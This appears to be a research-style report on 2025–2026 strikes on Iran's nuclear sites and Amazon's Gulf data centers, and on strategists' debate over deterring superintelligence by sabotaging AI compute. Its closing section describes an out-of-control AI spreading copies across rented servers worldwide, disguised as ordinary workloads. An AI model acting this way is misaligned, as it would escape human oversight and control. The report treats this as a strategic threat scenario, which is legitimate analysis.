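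This second round did little new damage to the enrichment plants, according to an Institute for Science and International Security analysis reported by The Jerusalem Post. The attackers prioritized places where Iran could turn enriched uranium into a weapon. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes a later assessment by the institute, which found that the strikes had wrecked critical facilities and killed people central to the weaponization work.

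Slattery and colleagues give two explanations for why the American estimate did not change. The United States had mostly aimed at other things, and after June 2025 few major nuclear targets remained that it could destroy easily and safely. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear program, told them that Iran still had all of its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably in places that American weapons could not reach. American officials considered sending troops to seize the uranium at Isfahan, which suggests that they did not expect bombing to destroy it.

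A truce began on April 7, and on June 17 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in which Iran promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear program. CSIS found that construction at Pickaxe Mountain continued at a high rate anyway. The truce had broken down by July, when President Trump announced that strikes were escalating and said that the United States would probably hit the mountain "pretty soon." In September, CSIS still counted the mountain among the few Iranian nuclear sites that the United States had not attacked.

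By early December there was again talk of renewed fighting. Zman Israel's *איראן ממשיכה להתחפר* (2026), a Hebrew commentary, claims that the centrifuges in Pickaxe Mountain are ready to run, which is far more than satellite images can show.

The same commentary highlights the new underground site between Isfahan and Natanz, which may be a missile base. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) cautions that the images do not establish a link to the nuclear program. Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, wants to see permanent buildings above ground before judging more confidently. Outsiders are bound to suspect any large tunnel in the area after two wars over the nuclear program.

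### What inspectors can no longer see

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing started that day and they never went. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels the United States later struck, but that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Without the attack, inspectors might have learned both within a day.

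The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* explains that inspectors returned in August and September, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, where Russia insisted on inspections during refueling. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for wider inspections, but Iran canceled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information.

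The second war stopped inspections again. In February 2026, shortly before it began, Iran had written to the IAEA that the attacks and the threat of more made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable." Inspectors visited Bushehr in early June, and later that month the agency's head said that wider inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility over the next reporting period. In September, four Western governments cited this as one reason for asking the agency's board to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

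The same governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

Both the strikes and Iran's restrictions on inspections, which began in 2021, reduced what inspectors knew about the country's uranium. The IAEA had also complained for years about undeclared nuclear work. But before June 2025, inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium, and they knew the size of the 60% stockpile almost to the kilogram. After the strikes, they had to rely on satellite images, which show trucks at a tunnel but not their cargo.

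Governments with good intelligence may know more than the IAEA does. But Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that each country has its own estimates, so negotiators who rely on them have no agreed facts to start from. For example, there is a dispute over what Iran moved into Pickaxe Mountain. Israel believes it knows, but neither the public nor the inspectors can check.

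### Whether force worked

One argument that the strikes worked is that nobody has publicly shown that Iran has enriched any uranium since June 2025. By late 2025, Iranian officials were saying that the damage had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Unlike earlier sabotage, the strikes hit nearly every stage of production at once, from making uranium gas to building centrifuges. After Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, Iran still had factories to replace them.

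Rebuilding would also be harder than before. Albright and colleagues found only minimal progress after five months, and noted that Iran would have to import many goods that renewed UN sanctions forbid. In Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026), Albright dismisses the argument that Iran gained from the second war. Sima Shine, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told the Daily Herald that Iran had lost scientists and missile launchers as well as centrifuge factories.

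Some American officials also say the strikes left Iran less able to stop future attacks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that Iran's weakened air defenses reduce the nuclear threat, because Iran could not protect its sites if it rushed to build a bomb. If Iranian leaders believe this, the strikes could delay a bomb for much longer than it would take to replace the destroyed machines.

The opposing view is that force gained limited time and had serious drawbacks. The American estimate that it gained nine months to a year supports this view, as does the uranium that no strike is known to have destroyed. CSIS argues that bombing Iran every few months is "insufficient and unsustainable" for preventing it from ever getting a bomb, and that only a diplomatic agreement with inspections is likely to last. It also expects Iran's nuclear ambitions to survive even if the United States manages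 to destroy Pickaxe Mountain.

The evidence supports the first view for large-scale enrichment, because Iran had spent more than twenty years building an industry with nearly 22,000 working centrifuges and could not replace all of it quickly or secretly. The second view is stronger for a single bomb, because the remaining work needs only a small plant, and Iran may already have the machines.

The length of the delay also depends on what the attackers do next. To keep Iran from rebuilding, they have to watch a growing number of tunnels without help from inspectors and be willing to strike again when they see something suspicious. Each new attack gives Iran another reason to keep inspectors out and to move what is left deeper underground.

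## What strikes on data centers destroyed

Iran has repeatedly hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf since March 2026, and in September Amazon announced that it could not recover some of the data stored there. The strikes disabled cloud services in two countries for months, and most customers moved their work elsewhere.

The sites belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents computing power to other companies and to governments. They are general cloud sites rather than clusters for training frontier AI models. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

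### The attacks

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Early the next day, something struck an AWS data center in the UAE. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 Amazon services failed in the region and that Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire. Late on March 2, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE. Another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Most reports date all three strikes to March 1, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) dates the second UAE strike and the Bahrain strike to March 2.

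Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

Around the end of March, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) threatened American technology companies in the region. Iran named 18 companies as "legitimate targets," including Nvidia, Cisco, Oracle and G42, the Emirati company leading the UAE's AI campus. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the IRGC warned employees to leave their workplaces, and that days later Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, the campus's 1 GW first phase.

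Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that a strike hit an Amazon facility there one day after the threat to the companies. On April 2, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain. It called this its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). However, Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon sites a month earlier.

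On July 21, after the truce between Iran and the United States had broken down, the IRGC claimed a bigger attack, saying it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. The IRGC called this a response to an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant that Iran is building (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*).

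### Confirmed damage and Iranian claims

Amazon confirmed the March strikes within two days but has said much less about the later ones, and in April it declined to comment on any specific strike. Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a telecommunications company that works with AWS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. The IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's government quickly denied it.

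The July claim had no independent support at first. The IRGC then released detailed satellite images that showed significant damage to two data centers in Bahrain. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that Bloomberg News compared the IRGC's images with images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. The Sentinel-2 images showed damage at both sites but were too coarse to show how bad it was.

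ACLED, a nonprofit that tracks armed conflicts, recorded strikes on one of these sites on July 18 and 21 and on the other on July 24, according to ICTbusiness. Batelco runs the first site, which also holds AWS equipment. If those dates are right, the missiles that the IRGC announced on July 21 hit a building that Amazon shares with a local company, so the description "Amazon's central data infrastructure" would be an exaggeration.

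| Date in 2026 | What Iran claimed | Response | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Responsibility for attacking Amazon | Amazon confirmed damage to three sites | Widespread outages |
| Early April | Destroyed Amazon's center in Bahrain | Amazon declined to comment, and Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco | A wider outage in Bahrain that month |
| Early April | Hit an Oracle data center in Dubai | Dubai denied it | None reported |
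| July 18–24 | Destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain | None in the first days | Satellite images of damage at two sites |

Iran therefore probably hit the Bahraini sites in July, but the evidence doesn't show that it destroyed them. The IRGC had already claimed in April that it had destroyed Amazon's center in Bahrain, so it was either exaggerating then or referring to a different building.

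AWS's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, as TechSpot points out, so any further damage in July would have had little immediate effect on customers.

### Outages and lost data

Amazon groups its data centers into regions, such as Bahrain or the UAE. Each region has several availability zones, and each zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should be able to keep working if one fails.

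This protects well against accidents, because separate zones rarely fail together. If a region has three zones, each with an independent 1% chance of a long outage in any year, the chance that at least two have one in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. That calculation does not apply in war, because the same enemy can damage several zones. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain affected multiple zones and exceeded what its design could withstand (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). The whole region went offline in April, when a second zone failed.

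The first strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Amazon initially estimated that recovery could take at least a day, Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported. On April 30, Amazon said its UAE region still could not reliably support customers' applications. As of late July, it had issued no further public update.

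In mid-September, damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions and had not said when it would finish repairs.

On September 15, 198 days after the first strike, Amazon announced that some of the data was permanently lost. In the UAE, it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the region's three zones, though it was still working on the other two. In Bahrain, it could not restore data stored only in that region.

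Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) describes the sites themselves as beyond reactivation. In the statements that Markovic and Haranas quote, Amazon makes the narrower claim that it cannot restore access to certain data and resources. It also says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and will report on its progress "in the coming months." Amazon plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, at least ten months after the first strike there.

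It is unclear which attacks caused the permanent losses in Bahrain. The July missiles may have destroyed equipment that had survived the drones and still held data Amazon could have recovered. In the UAE, Amazon confirmed only the March strikes, so drones alone may have been enough to cause permanent losses there.

Amazon said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either by restoring backups or by copying data they could still reach. Customers who had no copy outside the damaged sites permanently lost data.

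### Why repairs have taken so long

Six months without full service is comparable to the delay at Natanz, where Iran had not repaired the pilot enrichment plant five months after the June 2025 strikes. However, Amazon can buy replacement equipment much more freely than Iran can.

Money is unlikely to be Amazon's main problem. The company has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, or about $600 million a day. If replacing everything it lost in the Gulf cost a hypothetical $3 billion, about five days of that spending would cover it. AWS's revenue was a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the strikes began.

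The war itself is a more likely reason. Amazon said in March that recovery required a careful assessment of its operators' safety. Anything it repaired might also be hit again, as happened to sites in Bahrain in July. Markovic expects more attacks on AWS data centers in the region. Most of Amazon's customers are already working from other regions, so the company has had little reason to quickly return expensive equipment to within range of Iranian missiles.

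Six months is therefore a poor estimate of how long the repairs would take in peacetime, or for an owner that urgently needed the site. A government in a race for AI dominance might accept more danger and rebuild faster. But it might also have to replace $26 billion of servers and networks for each gigawatt of IT power, and find a supplier with enough chips.

### The planned AI campus

The attacks also cast doubt on the UAE's plan for a 5 GW AI campus. Officials had presented OpenAI as the first tenant when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. By September 2026 the lease was still unsigned, and the Journal wrote that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI did not respond to the Journal's request for comment.

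The Journal also argues that the attacks add a huge new risk for American companies considering investments of tens of billions of dollars in the Gulf. That is plausible, but the lease may be unsigned for other reasons. The deal was already nine months old when the first drone struck, and price, financing or export rules can also delay a contract for a gigawatt of computing. Not all work has stopped, since Reuters's sources expected the first phase to go ahead.

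Mohammed Soliman, an analyst who writes for the Middle East Institute, thinks Iran failed. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026), he argues that the strikes were a deliberate attempt to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans, but that commentators were wrong to declare those plans finished. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026), he challenges the proposal to move AI work out of the Gulf to safer places.

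Both articles appeared before Amazon announced the permanent losses and before the July strikes on Bahrain that ACLED recorded. Prospective tenants have had more reason to hesitate since then. In March they might have expected an outage to last a few days or weeks, but by September they knew that one could last more than six months and that some data might never be recovered.

A delay in the UAE would not necessarily slow American AI development much. Amazon recently announced a third data center campus in Louisiana, which brought its planned investment in that state to about $18 billion in 2026 alone. Companies that hesitate to build in the Gulf can put their chips in places that Iran cannot easily reach, if they can get enough power there. The UAE has more to lose because it wants the data centers on its own territory.

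### Whether such strikes could stop an AI program

Iran said it attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military, and it presented the April and July strikes as retaliation. It doesn't appear to have been trying to stop anyone from training a model. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the March attacks affected its work. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that analysts think the strikes signal a new kind of war as AI becomes more strategically important. But a strike can punish a company or a host country without destroying any particular computer, while one meant to end a training run has to hit the right site and keep the owner from continuing somewhere else.

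Iran also had unusually accessible targets. The UAE and Bahrain are small countries across the Gulf from Iran, and the locations of the sites were publicly known. An attack on the United States, where most known large AI sites are, would be much harder.

The buildings hit in the Gulf strikes are probably a fair guide to how well an AI data center would withstand an attack, because training models in a data center doesn't make it sturdier. The strikes are therefore good evidence that an unprotected AI site could be out of service for months after a fairly limited attack, but they don't show how long the owner's AI project would be delayed.

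How far an attack on a data center would set back an AI developer depends first on whether the model weights survive. Amazon's customers permanently lost only the data they had stored nowhere else, and an AI developer could cheaply keep copies of its weights at other sites. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days and sends a copy of the weights to another country every night. If an attack destroyed the training site on day 60, the company would lose at most one day of training and could resume as soon as it had enough chips elsewhere.

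Finding those chips could be much harder than finding room for a bank's software. Amazon could shift the work of two regions to the rest of its worldwide network, but replacing Colossus 2 would take the equivalent of seven data centers like Google's in Omaha. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions is an Amazon partner, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity already is. An AI company that lost its main cluster might have to take chips away from paying customers or outbid other companies for them. A similar attack may therefore delay a frontier training run more than the experience of Amazon's customers, who moved easily, would suggest.

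## What strategists conclude about destroying AI compute

Strategists disagree about whether the vulnerability of large AI data centers makes the world safer. Some expect rival states to keep each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Others doubt that a state could know when to carry out the threat, and fear that doing so would start a war between nuclear powers. Most stated their positions in 2025, before Iran hit the Amazon sites.

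### The case for sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that everyone would be in danger if it lost control of the AI. Its rivals would therefore want to stop the project. They expect rivals to start with spying and covert sabotage, and to attack data centers physically only if milder measures fail. A state that foresaw this might not bid for dominance at all.

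*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier AI projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. It adds that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An owner could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the AI race.

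They also propose ways to make the standoff less dangerous. Rivals would discuss which projects they would not tolerate, agree on the steps between a complaint and an attack, and let each other verify what their data centers were doing. The rivals would also avoid hardening their sites in ways that looked like preparation to seek dominance.

Some readers were unsure whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as a forecast of what great powers will do. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as both. They argue that states will want to sabotage dangerous projects whatever anyone recommends, so governments should organize that impulse before a crisis.

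Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat to destroy an AI project itself, which Hendrycks and Khoja liken to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, but MAD relies on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack.

The comparison with enrichment plants is less encouraging than some strategists suggest. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and its most highly enriched uranium is still unaccounted for. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on rivals seeing each other's projects, so a first strike on a data center could deprive the attacker of much of the information it would need to decide on a second.

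### Whether rivals can see the danger coming

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the theory's main weakness is the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. Chips, computing power and data centers are poor measures of it, he writes, because a better algorithm can matter as much as a bigger cluster. His example is R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than its American competitors. R1 surprised senior American officials who had presumably been following China's chip purchases. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply to Arnold.

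Progress might also come too quickly for spies to report it in time, or from several laboratories at once. Spying is itself provocative, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new model design and fail to act in time. The second mistake could be fatal if superintelligence brings dominance, so a frightened government would rather risk the first. The rival knows this and might attack first.

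A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Let p be the probability that a rival is about to achieve dominance, s the probability that an attack would prevent it, L the loss from being dominated, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile if:

p × s × L > C

Suppose leaders consider domination 20 times as bad as the consequences of an attack, and expect an attack to work half the time. They would attack whenever they put the chance that the danger of domination was real above 10%. Now suppose that chance is 2% in a given year, and that the intelligence services would raise an alarm 90% of the time if the danger was real and 10% of the time if it was not. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real would be about 16%. That is above the leaders' threshold, so they would attack, even though about five alarms in six would be false.

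These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. Leaders would act on weaker evidence the more they feared superintelligence. Images of a data center would add little to that evidence, since they rarely show whether its chips are training a model.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that verification would reduce the problem. Both points are reasonable, but verification requires the rival's consent, which is hardest to get when both sides expect an attack.

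The two sides also disagree about where a state could set the threshold for an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI advances in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human help. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

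In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might take only days or weeks, so a rival that waited for one to begin would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could then agree on limits that apply before a recursion begins, and that a threat can deter without a precise line. For example, no enemy has tested how damaging a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

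Ambiguity works better with a national blackout, because everyone can recognize one after it happens. But a company that automates its research gradually could go from human researchers with AI assistants to AI researchers with human supervisors without outsiders noticing. Even its staff might disagree about when it had crossed the line.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the threat is credible. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they were unsure that an attack would work. Data centers can be rebuilt, and their owners can move training elsewhere. Most people regard training a model as legitimate business and firing missiles at a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that attitude to change once officials understand the stakes. They point out that mutual assured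 destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the American research organization RAND, makes a stronger version of this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hundreds may be more than an attacker would need to stop one company, but the estimate is reasonable for a whole country's AI industry. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalog have only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so even destroying all of them would leave more than half intact.

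In an earlier RAND critique, Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that the threat might fail even if the rival believed it. The rival would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having it destroyed, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish first.

This understates the losses from an attack. A state that gives up a dangerous training run can still use the data center to serve customers or train ordinary models. If an attack destroyed Colossus 2, its owner would lose both the project and a site worth about $47 billion at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt. But that prospect may not deter a government that expects to win control of the world's most powerful technology.

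Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that won't stop. Threats tied to the riskiest methods could push the rival toward safer ones, and spending on protecting its sites would leave it less for research. If it refused to negotiate and kept hardening its sites, others would at least know its intentions.

Critics also say that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM would make the first strike a permanent policy. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other closely, and avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, they would make society and their AI industries more resilient, partly by hardening, hiding and dispersing data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing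 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues that the United States should aim to be able to survive whatever happens on the way to advanced AI, rather than to win the race or restrict it.

Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. An AI might become superhuman at programming years before it could speed up biology, where experiments take time. No country would then suddenly gain power over the rest, so no one would have a good reason to attack. If he is wrong and a lead of a few months turns into dominance, resilient data centers would mainly protect the winner. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that small gaps are harmless, but argue that an intelligence recursion could very quickly turn a small gap into a large one.

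The Gulf evidence gives some support to Mazarr's view of how owners will behave. After the March strikes, Emirati officials started planning to disperse and protect data centers, which MAIM's supporters would prefer states not to do. Owners have good reason to protect expensive sites, regardless of how that affects the strategic balance.

### Models and exercises

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to study this contest. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, although both would gain from cooperating. For example, suppose each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim gets 1. Sabotage is better for each country whatever the other does, so both choose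 it and get 2 points instead of 3.

In RAND's version, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes each make the contest less stable when added. This supports the prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will be tempted to sabotage each other, but not the hope that the threat alone will be enough, because both sides carry out sabotage in this outcome.

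Another RAND report models the earlier decision of whether to speed up AI development, in which each side weighs the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks. Models like these show what a conclusion depends on, but they rest on assumptions about how much each government values each outcome, which is what the strategists disagree about.

RAND has also run exercises in which participants play senior American officials and advise the president. In one, *Infinite Potential*, about a Chinese program to build human-level AI, players had to judge whether claims about AI capabilities were true, including those implied by China's timetable. They would have lacked the firm evidence of danger that MAIM requires. The scenario was not about bombing data centers, so it is weak evidence of whether real officials would order an attack.

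### A treaty backed by force

Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal to bomb rogue data centers differs from MAIM in that the bombing would enforce an international ban. In 2025, MIRI researchers published a detailed draft of such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Members would move their AI chips into registered sites, where inspectors could count them and check their use. Force would be a last resort against a state that kept building toward superintelligence despite diplomatic and economic pressure.

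The treaty addresses several objections to MAIM. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is much clearer than "a dangerous project," and a large group of unregistered chips would be a violation whatever their use, so an attacker would not have to guess a model's abilities from outside. The members would also have agreed in advance on what justified force, so an attack would be less likely to look like the start of a general war.

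Consolidation mainly helps enforcers by making hidden chips stand out. If nearly all legal chips are in monitored buildings, investigators can concentrate on chips elsewhere. MIRI's approach is almost the opposite of Mazarr's, which would disperse data centers to protect them.

The treaty would be hardest to enforce against one of its leading members. A coalition that included both the United States and China might credibly threaten a small country that had a secret cluster. But if either of those two broke the agreement, the others would face a nuclear-armed opponent, which is the same problem that makes MAIM doubtful. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that further advances in AI could make it less effective.

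According to MIRI, any plan of this kind assumes that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and that doing so would prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI. Whether an attack can prevent it depends on what the owner has left afterward.

### What survives and what can be replaced

An enriched uranium stockpile is a fixed amount of material. If Iran divided its 60% uranium equally among ten places, each would have enough for about one bomb, and destroying nine would remove 90% of the threat. Each copy of an AI model's weights, however, is the whole model. Destroying nine of ten copies would achieve nothing, because the owner could make more from the tenth.

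Model weights are also easier to store than enriched uranium. A model with a trillion weights fits on one portable drive, and 16 H100 chips have enough memory to run it at eight bits per weight. Based on Epoch AI's cost figure for Google's Omaha site, that much computing capacity would cost about $720,000. An attack on the main cluster could therefore stop a developer from training its next model but leave the current one in use.

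A small surviving site could continue the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter, though probably more slowly. If 16 H100s could run 50 AI researchers at a time, 10,000 researchers would need only 3,200 H100s, a third of the size at which unconcealed sites become mostly detectable. But the researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and training the improved models would take much more computing power.

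Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. It would then have its own copy and less reason to attack. One defender of MAIM replied in the comments on their essay that theft is arguably itself a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for protecting models from theft by foreign governments, using strict internal partitions and one-way data links. Keeping copies of a model's weights in several places protects them from bombing but makes them easier to steal. A couple of encrypted backups in guarded vaults would mostly address both risks.

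Replacing the chips is much harder than copying the weights, but the world makes a lot of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that global capacity more than doubled in the year to December 2026, growing by roughly 330,000 H100-equivalents a week. Colossus 2 has about as much capacity as the world adds in a month, though the figure could be from two weeks to five months because the coverage of Epoch AI's catalog is uncertain. An owner who could buy a fifth of new chips would need five times as long to replace it.

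The same growth limits the effect of a larger attack. Suppose a country's computing capacity grows 2.1-fold a year, as the world's did, and an attack destroys a share d of it without disrupting deliveries of new chips. The time it takes to return to its old capacity is:

years to recover = ln(1 + d) ÷ ln(2.1)

A country that lost half its AI computing capacity would return to its pre-attack level in about seven months, and one that lost 90% would do so in about ten. Two years after the attack, the country that lost 90% would have 80% of the capacity it would have had otherwise. Recovery would take longer if the country had nowhere to put the new chips, but sites already under construction at the time of the attack could house many of them.

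If chip deliveries stopped, a country could not replace a large cluster for years. Iran, by contrast, built its centrifuges in its own workshops. Almost all advanced chips come from TSMC, so a war over Taiwan could leave American and Chinese companies with mainly the chips they already had and those China could make itself.

| | Enrichment program | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Stored product | Uranium, a fixed amount | Weights, which anyone who has them can copy |
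| Machines | Many states could make basic centrifuges | Few companies can make advanced chips |
| Least needed to do harm | About 1,000 older centrifuges for a bomb a year | 16 H100s to run a trillion-weight model |
| Needed to compete with rivals | Not much more, since a few bombs may deter an enemy | Hundreds of thousands of chips, and more every year |

An attack on AI compute would do the most damage to a project that was trying to stay ahead, particularly if its owner could not get new chips, and the least to one that had already trained the model its rivals feared. To stop that model, an attacker would have to strike before it was finished, when the evidence that it was dangerous would be weakest.

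### Owners with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed their nuclear sites. Most frontier AI compute is in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and could also retaliate in many other ways. The Gulf strikes are a partial exception, because Iran hit an American company's property. But that property was in other countries, and the United States was already at war with Iran.

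In 1963 and 1964, American leaders considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear weapons program, a precedent that *Superintelligence Strategy* briefly mentions. China was close to testing its first bomb, and President Kennedy feared that the bomb would make China far more dangerous. In July 1963, he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

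American officials and military planners kept studying options for attacking China's nuclear facilities. In April 1964, Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council concluded that an attack would at best shut them down for perhaps four or five years. He also warned that the United States might not have found them all. He judged that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack.

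President Johnson's senior advisers agreed on September 15 that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack unprovoked, though they would consider striking the facilities if the two countries were already fighting for some other reason. American intelligence had recently estimated that the test would probably not happen before the end of the year, because China seemed to lack the nuclear material. China tested its bomb on October 16. Satellite images had shown that the test site was almost ready, but analysts had misjudged the enrichment program that supplied the uranium.

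The United States decided not to attack China's nuclear facilities, even though it had an enormous nuclear arsenal and China had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking them in 1969, after China had tested several weapons, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react, but the Soviet Union didn't attack either. Today, the United States and China could each respond to an attack on its data centers by striking the other.

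MAIM's supporters can reply that the stakes would be higher with AI. American officials accepted a Chinese bomb because they believed they could deter China from using it. If they had expected the bomb to let China rule the world, they might have decided differently. But they would have needed to be confident of that before the test, and they misjudged even when it would happen.

The 1964 advisers' exception for an existing war may be the most relevant part of the precedent, because states have mostly attacked data centers during wars that began for other reasons. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, each might attack the other's AI sites with much less hesitation, and neither would need to prove that a model was about to become superintelligent.

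### An AI that copies itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* also counts losing control of an AI as a reason for sabotage. Bombing the data center where the AI was trained would help only if the AI was still there. A thousand copies of a trillion-weight model, each running on 16 H100s, would need 16,000 chips, or about 0.05% of the world's capacity. If the copies ran on rented servers in many countries, each would look like an ordinary customer's work, and any that survived could make more copies.

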